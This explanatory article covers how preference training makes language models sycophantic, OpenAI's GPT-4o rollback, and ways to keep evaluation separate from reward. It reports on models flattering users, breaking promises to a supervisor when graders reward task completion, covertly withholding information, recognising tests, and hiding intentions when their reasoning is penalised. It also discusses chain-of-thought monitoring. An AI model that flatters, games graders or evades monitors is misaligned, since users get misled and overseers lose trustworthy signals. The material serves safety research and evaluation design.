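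Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a language model that graded answers against written criteria. They had searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that could lead the grader to favour sycophantic answers. After a short run of 1,000 steps, models trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played them down. When the researchers picked values at random instead, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The 2.95-point increase is far smaller than the one in the worked example, and the bias came from the grader's instructions rather than from people.

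### Whether a different algorithm would help

DPO and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, are designed to reach the same optimal policy. If the theory is right, a developer who switches between them without changing the preference data keeps the bias.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly, objected to each answer in 11 different ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) had raised this rate from 12% to 32%. The researchers then retrained the pre-DPO version on the same preference pairs, using six other methods that contrast a preferred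 answer with a rejected one. All six raised the rate at least as much as DPO had. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the rise.

The inference therefore holds for methods that learn from the difference between two answers, but not for all methods, because one that ignores the rejected answers did reduce the problem with the same data. Changing the data had a larger effect. In about half of the OLMo pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. DPO with these labels produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the model's starting rate.

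The OLMo result is harder to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy comes from a visible preference for agreement. A language model rated how strongly each answer in the data endorsed the user's stance, and by those ratings preferred answers agreed no more than rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. A bias statistic for those pairs would presumably be negative, yet training made OLMo much more likely to give way to users.

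Blank and colleagues explain this by the reward that the pairs imply. If one model wrote all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Qwen3-32B, the preferred model, gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so this reward favours giving way, even on prompts outside the data. Across 15 other training runs with different pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

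The theorems that lead from a reward to a policy still hold, but the step from reviewers' choices to the reward is weaker, because Shapira and colleagues assume that reviewers compare answers to the same prompts where the drift occurs. In the OLMo data, only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. A developer who read through the pairs looking for flattery would find little to remove, and when Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that an automated method had flagged, sycophancy didn't fall. They suggest instead taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

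Some changes to the algorithm could still limit the amplification. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that the KL penalty introduces its own bias, which in extreme cases causes "preference collapse", where the model almost never gives the answers that a minority prefers. The paper proposes a different penalty, which is meant to make the model's probabilities match reviewers' preferences. If the chatbot had only two possible answers about the warranty, this penalty would hold agreement at 62%, while the standard objective moves it towards 100% as β grows. The customer would still hear the false answer about twice as often as from the base model. To reduce agreement further with the same comparisons, a developer has to correct the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents the rise.

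A new algorithm or a corrected reward does not address a model's tendency to agree that was already there before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage for three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks covering factual pushback, opinions and personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score after fine-tuning on worked examples. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a stage after preference training that uses rewards from automatic checks.

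These figures are compatible with the theorems, which predict a fall in agreement when the reward gap is negative and little change when the model already agrees nearly all the time. The figures also depend heavily on the test. On factual pushback, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate by 3.3 points, from 60.5%, whereas Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points, from 12%. The figures provide little evidence about human approval, since language models wrote or judged most of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the worked examples also came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so some of the agreement that appears early in these open models may come from other companies' reviewers.

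## Keeping evaluation separate from reward

Reviewers who prefer agreeable answers will also approve of a model that training has made more agreeable, so a developer can't use their ratings to tell whether the training went wrong. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which the company considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say what the primary signal measured.

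A modest shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees with the user's false belief, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the thumbs signal, the agreeing answer's reward minus the correction's is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time then agrees about 5% of the time after training at a β of 5. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the difference +0.2, and the same training raises agreement to about 54%.

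The standard offline tests and the A/B test looked good before launch, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its published description of intended behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' ratings, and it decided to launch the model.

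OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

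Accounts of the testers' warning differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites *New York Times* reporting that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In that account, the version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and management put engagement first. In both accounts, the company let the users' response outweigh its own specialists' doubts.

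The cause of the problem is less certain than the failure to catch it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs reward probably contributed, but this has not been proven. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the thumbs and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended the accompanying evaluations.

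OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to try new versions early. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company has since retired GPT-4o. It says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports this figure without explaining which of the changes produced it.

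### When a test shares the reward's bias

In the GPT-4o process, thumbs ratings were both part of the reward and one of the measures in the A/B test. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, a reward that includes these ratings makes the model more agreeable, and users in the A/B test then give it more thumbs-up whether or not its answers have improved.

The test was sound by the usual statistical standard, since its users rated new answers and their ratings had not been used to train the version under test. But they were the same kind of people as the users whose ratings had been used in training, and they clicked the same buttons for the same reasons. Participants in the *Science* experiments on personal conflicts rated affirming replies more highly, so a version of ChatGPT whose only change was to affirm people more could plausibly win an A/B test.

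A larger sample of users wouldn't have helped. It would have reduced random error and given a more precise estimate of what users like, including agreement. This is why the testers' vague unease deserved more weight than such a small group would usually get. They judged the model against a description of how it should behave, and they weren't seeking advice about their own lives. When two measurements with different biases disagree, that is evidence that one of them fails to capture something.

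A test with a different bias can reveal the problem. Judged only by evaluators' approval, all three training runs in Wen and colleagues' experiments would have looked successful. The researchers could see otherwise because they had an answer key for the reading questions and a full set of tests for the programs, neither of which depended on an evaluator's impression.

### Dividing up the judgements

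A team can start by listing every point at which someone judges an output and everything that happens to that judgement afterwards. For the shop's chatbot, the list might look like this:

| Judgement | Where it goes | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Employee approves or rejects a draft | Gate, and also the reward | Lets friendly drafts through unchecked |
| Customer clicks a thumb | Monthly report | Favours welcome answers |
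| Paid reviewer compares two answers | Reward | Favours confident, detailed answers |
| Warranty specialist checks an answer against the terms | Held-out evaluation | Strict about wording, indifferent to tone |
| Manager chooses which version to ship | Release | Follows whatever the monthly report measures |

The rejection rate at the gate can't serve as an evaluation, because the same employee's clicks also train the policy. The customers' thumbs ratings still influence which version the manager keeps, even though they don't enter the reward directly, because the manager sees them in the monthly report.

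The team then reserves some prompts, reviewers and criteria for evaluation before it collects any judgements. Splitting the prompts at random often doesn't separate them enough. If 40 customers ask about water damage in slightly different words, a random split puts some of their questions in training and some in the evaluation, and a model can pass by learning that one answer. Splitting by topic or product avoids this. The team should also divide the reviewers, because a model can learn one group's tastes, such as a fondness for numbered steps, and then look better to that group than to anyone else. The evaluation's scoring guide should stay out of the instructions for the reward, or training will push the model towards whatever the guide mentions.

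None of this changes the direction of the bias, as the GPT-4o test showed. The evaluation needs reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes from the people who supply the reward. If customers supply the reward, the evaluator should be someone who can check the answers against the warranty terms and isn't trying to get a phone repaired. The AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers. He considers whether one person does both an important and understudied question. Outsiders' evaluations will have faults too. For example, an outsider may prefer a stiff, legalistic reply that confuses customers, which the customers' ratings would reveal.

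It can also help if the evaluators work for a different organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that assess AI models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. An outsider is more likely than the team that wrote a test to ask why it covers one failure and not another, although OpenAI still decides what access the assessors get.

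### Deciding in advance what blocks a release

Before the team sees any results, it should write down which ones will stop a release. For example, the shop might hold back any version that misstates the warranty in more than 2% of the specialist's checks, or that agrees with customers' false beliefs more often than the current version does. The team should also write down who can override a failed test, and require that person to record a reason.

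Impressions are harder to turn into rules. If any tester's unease could stop a launch, a company that changes its model often might never ship, since testers who know the old version well may dislike almost any change. But a company that ignores unease would repeat the GPT-4o decision. A workable compromise is to require an investigation before launch whenever a tester reports that a model feels off. The team writes prompts to find out what has changed and runs them on the old and new versions. In OpenAI's case, a few dozen prompts in which users describe bad plans might have turned a feeling about tone into a count of how often the model encouraged such plans.

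OpenAI has since extended such checks beyond the final launch. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review between research, internal use and public release, and says that OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI links the stricter requirements to an incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that OpenAI will delay a model over dangerous actions, but it doesn't establish that the company would do so over flattery.

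### How repeated selection uses up a test

Even a well-separated evaluation loses value each time a team uses it to choose. Take 20 versions of the chatbot that are equally good, and an evaluation whose score for each version has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is roughly the error from 500 yes-or-no checks at a pass rate of 70%. The team ships the version with the highest score. Because all 20 are equally good, that version won by luck, and its expected lead is

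$$\text{expected lead} = m_N \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $m_N$ is the average value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 versions, $m_N$ is about 1.87, so the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is. The overestimate is 2.3 points with 5 versions and 5.0 with 100. If all the versions answer the same questions, they share part of the error and the overestimate is smaller.

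Choosing the version with the highest score still makes sense when the versions really differ. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 will score about 5.3 points above the average, and half of that lead, about 2.6 points, will be a real gain. Reporting the full 5.3 would overstate it. The team can get an unbiased estimate by measuring the winner again on prompts it did not use to make the choice.

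Testing on new prompts removes luck but not bias. Suppose instead that the 20 versions are equally accurate but differ in how much they flatter, so that their true thumbs-up rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The most flattering version again leads by about 3.7 points, and a second A/B test on new users will show about the same lead. Choosing a version this way is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, so it selects for whatever raises the rating, including flattery.

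A pass mark also becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. Given the same measurement error, a version whose true score is 2 points below the mark will pass about 16% of the time. If a team submits five such versions in turn and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%. If the fifth version passes, the team may believe that it fixed the problem when the pass was only due to measurement error.

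A test also becomes less useful when developers read its failures. Someone who sees that the model mishandled a question about cracked screens will write training examples about cracked screens, and the score will rise faster than the model's general reliability. A common precaution is to keep two sets of prompts. The team examines one as often as it likes, while a colleague outside the team runs the other only on release candidates, reports just a pass or fail for each, and replaces the prompts after a few attempts. The team still learns something about the second set from each result, so this precaution slows the problem but doesn't prevent it.

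### Replacing human reward with checks and principles

The strictest separation removes reviewers' ratings from the reward. The reward comes instead from automatic tests, outcomes that a program can check, or AI graders that follow written principles, and people evaluate the finished model. Because the policy never trains on human approval, a favourable human evaluation is better evidence that the answers are good. Anyone can also read written principles and object to them, whereas the preferences a reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons are hard to inspect.

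The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A language model wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and the developers trained the model on the revisions. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced reviewers' judgements of harmlessness in training the reward model. Human preferences still supplied the reward for helpfulness, so the separation was only partial.

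More recent methods have the model itself use the written rules. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers taught two models to read and reason about a written specification against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the models may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

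Under this approach, people judge the training setup more than individual answers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend using manual review and AI agents to clean up training data, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress.

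*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) makes a theoretical case for written prohibitions. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, so a single comparison mixes accuracy, tone, length and other qualities, and reviewers can mistake agreement with the user for quality. An answer either breaks a prohibition such as "do not fabricate citations" or it doesn't, and reviewers can check this without weighing everything else. Each new prohibition rules out some bad answers without readmitting any that were already ruled out. On this view, developers should train on prohibitions where they can and use preferences only for qualities such as creativity or tone.

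The argument is weakest where sycophancy is most common. A reply that encourages someone to send an angry message to a friend may contain no false statement and break no rule, and enforcing a ban on "undue agreement" requires the same kind of judgement as comparing replies. Ruling out known errors also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are good. The paper presents no new experiments. Its main example is research in which models improved at mathematics when training only penalised wrong solutions, but a program could check every solution in that research. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, Anthropic's model, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, yet in their tests Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time a user challenged it.

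Graders have their own biases, which may or may not resemble those of human reviewers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader increased inappropriate agreement when its criteria stressed supportiveness, and Wen and colleagues' two easy tests let incorrect programs earn the reward. If the grader is a language model whose developer trained it on human preferences, it may reintroduce the reviewers' preference for agreement into the reward.

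The model may also learn to work out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other's, the roles are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

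The version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that graders reward finishing, and 9% when they said that graders reward honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, while the balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. These models had no safety training and had learnt their beliefs from false documents, so the percentages don't predict how a released product would behave. But they indicate that more training on automatic rewards can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants.

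Keeping an evaluation's prompts and criteria out of training may not separate it from reward, because a model that tries to infer what graders reward can do the same with the evaluation's grader, even an unfamiliar one. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that chose what users wanted and explained in its reasoning that graders would reward this choice. Anyone who saw only the choice would have taken it as a sign of loyalty to users. An evaluation is harder to game if it resembles ordinary use, or if it includes evidence that the model had no incentive to shape.

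### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

One such source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training pushes the model to write reasoning that looks good, and the reasoning becomes less useful as evidence.

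OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intentions. Strong pressure on the reasoning could improve performance in the short run, but the company advised against it. Its September 2026 guidelines therefore recommend, according to The Indian Express, that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The grader scores the result, and a separate monitor reads the reasoning.

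Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader can make the reward less accurate. The grader may give full marks to a correct answer that the model reached by guessing or by finding the answer key. It also can't penalise a plan to deceive the user unless the deception shows in the answer. A developer who hides the reasoning accepts some errors in the reward in exchange for a better chance of detecting them later.

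The rule should not cover the record of what the model did. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, a reviewer who sees only an incomplete log can reward an assistant that hides its errors. A grader should therefore see the commands the assistant ran, the error messages and the state of the files, preferably in a record that the assistant can't edit. The rule should still cover the model's reasoning, whose value as evidence depends on the model having no incentive to make it look good.

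It is uncertain how much this protection will achieve in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they do write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects, based on these results, that monitoring will get harder as models grow. Hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents one cause of the problem but not these others.

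*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a model's reasoning for being informative about its output rather than for looking well behaved. The reward is based on mutual information, which is high when knowing the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. It needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy the monitor that will later inspect it. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been degraded. However, the method still trains the reasoning directly, so a developer who adopts it needs to measure the benefit with something other than mutual information.

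### The cost of unused judgements

The policy can't learn from judgements that a team reserves for evaluation. When judgements are plentiful, the loss is small. If the random error of a reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, holding back a fifth of them increases that error by about 12%. Excluding a whole type of judgement does more harm, because the reward then has no information about whatever only that type captures. For example, customers notice at once when a reply about a broken phone is accurate but cold, but a reward based only on automatic checks would not penalize it.

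The team can recover some of this value without putting raw ratings into the reward. An employee can investigate a thumbs-down and, if the answer was wrong, write a corrected version for training. Customers won't flag errors they don't recognise, though, so the team also needs to check ordinary answers at random. The team can also train on old evaluation prompts once it has replaced them, so the loss is temporary.

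When good judgement is scarce, it is usually more useful for evaluation than for training the reward model. If the warranty specialist can check 200 answers a month and the reward model already learns from 20,000 comparisons by other people, adding the specialist's verdicts would increase its data by only 1%. Used for evaluation, the same 200 checks can show whether 5% or 15% of the answers are wrong, which the comparisons cannot show. The case for using the specialist in training is stronger if they write the principles for an AI grader, because their knowledge then affects every score. Someone else, preferably with different blind spots, would then have to evaluate the result.

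## Setting up the reviewer's task

The shop's warranty specialist can check only a small share of the chatbot's answers, so other people have to judge the rest. The shop could ask the customers who wrote the questions, or pay reviewers who have no phone to repair.

### Users or independent reviewers

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic rewards and policies than ratings by independent reviewers. They offer two explanations for why reviewers favour agreement with a false belief. A reviewer may prefer the reply that feels more supportive, even without sharing the belief. Or the reviewer may hold the belief and pick the answer that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Self-agreement is more likely when prompt writers do the rating, because someone who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds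 it, while an independent reviewer may not.

Suppose, for illustration, that people who believe the warranty covers water damage prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and people who don't believe it do so 35% of the time. If customers who hold this belief rate the answers to their own questions, the reward gap is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If independent reviewers rate them and one in five shares the belief, they prefer agreement 44% of the time and the gap is −0.24. But if 70% of the reviewers share the belief, they prefer agreement 66.5% of the time and the gap is 0.69. Independent reviewers help most with mistakes that few of them share. If they prefer agreement because it seems kinder, replacing the customers with them may achieve little.

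Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and no direct test appears to have been published since. A test would have prompt authors and outsiders judge the same answers to the same prompts, train a reward model on each group's choices and compare the reward gaps. The nearest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets, in which Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. This difference is consistent with the conjecture but can't isolate the effect of authorship, because the Community Alignment annotators were both outsiders and authors. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the 3,603 annotators first judged answers to set prompts, then wrote their own prompts and judged those answers too. Their instructions were to follow their personal preferences,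 values and interests. Comparing each annotator's choices on the two kinds of prompt would come closer to isolating the effect, although people may write about different topics from those in the set prompts.

Independent reviewers also lack information that only the user has. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their posts with the emotions that readers saw in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers from the writer's own social group did only slightly better than others. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found a similar difficulty when outsiders judged answers to prompts that included a particular user's needs. Two people chose the same answer only 40% of the time, but the paper treats this result as inconclusive because the sample was so small.

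It makes sense to ask outside reviewers and customers about what each group can know, rather than choose one group to judge everything. An outsider can establish that the warranty excludes water damage, but only the customer knows whether the reply explained what to do next, or whether a repair at that price is any use to them.

Users can provide plenty of feedback at low cost, but their work is hard to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a platform can't plant questions with known answers among a user's own, or require the user to judge the same pair of answers twice. The paper instead proposes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user is, so that the developer can filter out careless choices. This would catch someone who clicks at random, but not a customer who reads both answers carefully and believes the false one.

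### What the reviewer sees

Even independent reviewers usually read the user's opinion before they judge the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference datasets favored agreeable answers more strongly overall when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, though the pattern varied across datasets. The shop could remove this influence by showing reviewers "Does the warranty cover water damage?" instead of "My warranty covers water damage, so how do I claim?"

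The closest evidence for this kind of blinding comes from language models, not people. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models deferred to a wrong opinion less often when the prompt attributed it to a third person than when the user stated it in the first person. A team using an AI grader could try the same rewording, though the models in the study were answering questions, not grading answers.

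If the reviewer can't see the customer's mistaken opinion about the warranty, they can't judge whether the reply cleared it up. Some answers also reveal the hidden opinion by opening with "You're right". The shop can deal with the first problem by splitting the review into two steps. The reviewer first sees the neutral question and judges whether the answer is correct, then sees the customer's full message and judges whether the answer helps.

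There is better evidence for hiding where an answer came from. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw one of four labels on every comment or, in a control group, no label. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments scored about 3.4 when the label said that a human had written them, alone or with AI assistance. They scored 2.5 with an AI label, 2.6 with "AI with human assistance" and 2.4 with no label. Labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. People who saw either human label spent about three minutes less on the task but were about as confident as everyone else.

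The risk arises in preference data when a reviewer compares a model's draft with an employee's rewrite. If the screen shows which is which, the reviewer may accept a bad argument because a colleague wrote it. Hiding the label is easy, and in this experiment the group without labels judged bad reasoning most harshly. The order of the answers can matter too. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) offers a simple template. Its 100 annotators saw an AI answer and a real answer from a discussion platform side by side, in random order and without labels.

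Reviewers should still see evidence about the answer itself. A reviewer of code needs test results and error messages, and a reviewer of factual answers needs the source. The instructions for the preference dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) encouraged annotators to search the internet. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) suggests tools that show annotators the key passages of a cited source, because they may otherwise reward citations they haven't read.

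Reviewers don't always use the sources they have. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared 7 annotators inside an organisation with 24 outside it, who communicated less closely with the developers. The two groups gave equal weight to correcting the model's answers, but the external annotators gave less weight to correcting the source passages it had retrieved and reported reading fewer of them. The groups were small and differed in more than their communication, but the result suggests that developers should explain to reviewers why the sources matter and tell them when they have missed something.

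### One preference or several questions

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey on what people want from AI, in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value. Yet the usual comparison task doesn't ask reviewers about truth. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* observes that many annotation protocols leave the criteria unstated, especially when the annotators are experts. Reviewers then decide privately how much a pleasant tone makes up for an error, and the record shows only which response they chose.

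The alternative is to ask separately whether an answer is correct, whether it is useful and whether the reviewer likes it. Suppose the chatbot gives two answers to the customer who wants to claim for water damage:

- **Answer A:** "Sorry to hear about your phone! You're covered. Fill in the claim form and we'll send a replacement."
- **Answer B:** "The warranty doesn't cover water damage. We can inspect the phone for a fee and quote for a repair."

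On a scale from 1 to 7, the specialist scores correctness and the customer scores usefulness and liking. Answer A gets 1 for correctness but 6 for usefulness and 7 for liking, because the customer doesn't yet know that the claim will fail. Answer B gets 7, 4 and 2. Which answer wins depends on how the shop combines the scores.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's overall preference | Chosen | Rejected | A |
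| Plain average of the three scores | 4.67 | 4.33 | A |
| Average with correctness counted twice | 3.75 | 5.00 | B |
| Average of correctness and usefulness | 3.50 | 5.50 | B |
| Correctness of at least 5, then highest usefulness | Excluded | 4 | B |

Asking separate questions doesn't help if the shop then averages the scores, because the customer's two favourable scores outweigh the specialist's. This happens partly because the customer judged usefulness without knowing the facts. If the customer saw the specialist's verdict first, answer A's usefulness score might fall from 6 to 1. Its plain average would then be 3.00, and answer B would win under plain averaging too.

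A minimum for correctness is the safest of these rules when someone can check the facts, because a pleasing style can't make up for a false claim. The model can still learn to please reviewers, for instance by leaving out unwelcome facts, so the correctness question has to cover omissions too. The rule is less useful for advice about a quarrel, which may have no correct answer, but reviewers can still answer narrower questions, such as whether the reply considered the other person's side.

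People can answer such questions with reasonable consistency. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 interactions by asking whether the user had given a cue, whether the model had shifted towards it and whether the answer had become worse as a result. Pairs of annotators agreed on 81%, 83% and 88% of items respectively, and on 86% of the final verdicts. Two of the annotators had helped write the paper, so other reviewers might agree less. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) had three expert social scientists score 280 AI-assisted research outputs on feasibility, the credibility of the causal argument and consistency, without knowing which system had produced them. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.67. Neither result shows that separate scores train a better model than one overall preference.

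Reviewers may also use a scoring scale differently, so that one person's 5 is another's 7, a problem that comparisons avoid. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites earlier evidence that preferences vary less between annotators than ratings do, though they still vary a lot. A team can combine both approaches by asking reviewers which answer is more useful and which they like more, but having them judge the correctness of each answer separately, since both may be false.

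### Critiques, evidence and debate

A reviewer who can't find an error alone may find it with help from another model. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in other models' output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more problems also tends to report more that don't exist.

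Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI assistant's work a reviewer should see. The task was to decide whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, using 1,918 sentences with verified labels. An AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI rater raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

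The researchers then recruited from the same pool of raters, divided them into ten groups that each received different help or none, and spread earlier participants evenly across the groups. They compared accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Only the search results and quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, although their screens had warned them that the AI could be mistaken.

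With majority votes from people who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. By a later round, the raters' unassisted accuracy had risen with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. Showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made them less accurate than working alone. A team that tests its assistant only once, while its reviewers have little practice, may therefore keep using it after it starts to make them less accurate.

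Another way to help reviewers is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, with GPT-4o as the debaters or the adviser. There were 448 sessions of each kind. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics from science and technology, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue the cases. Their experiments had 507 participants in total.

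| Study | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

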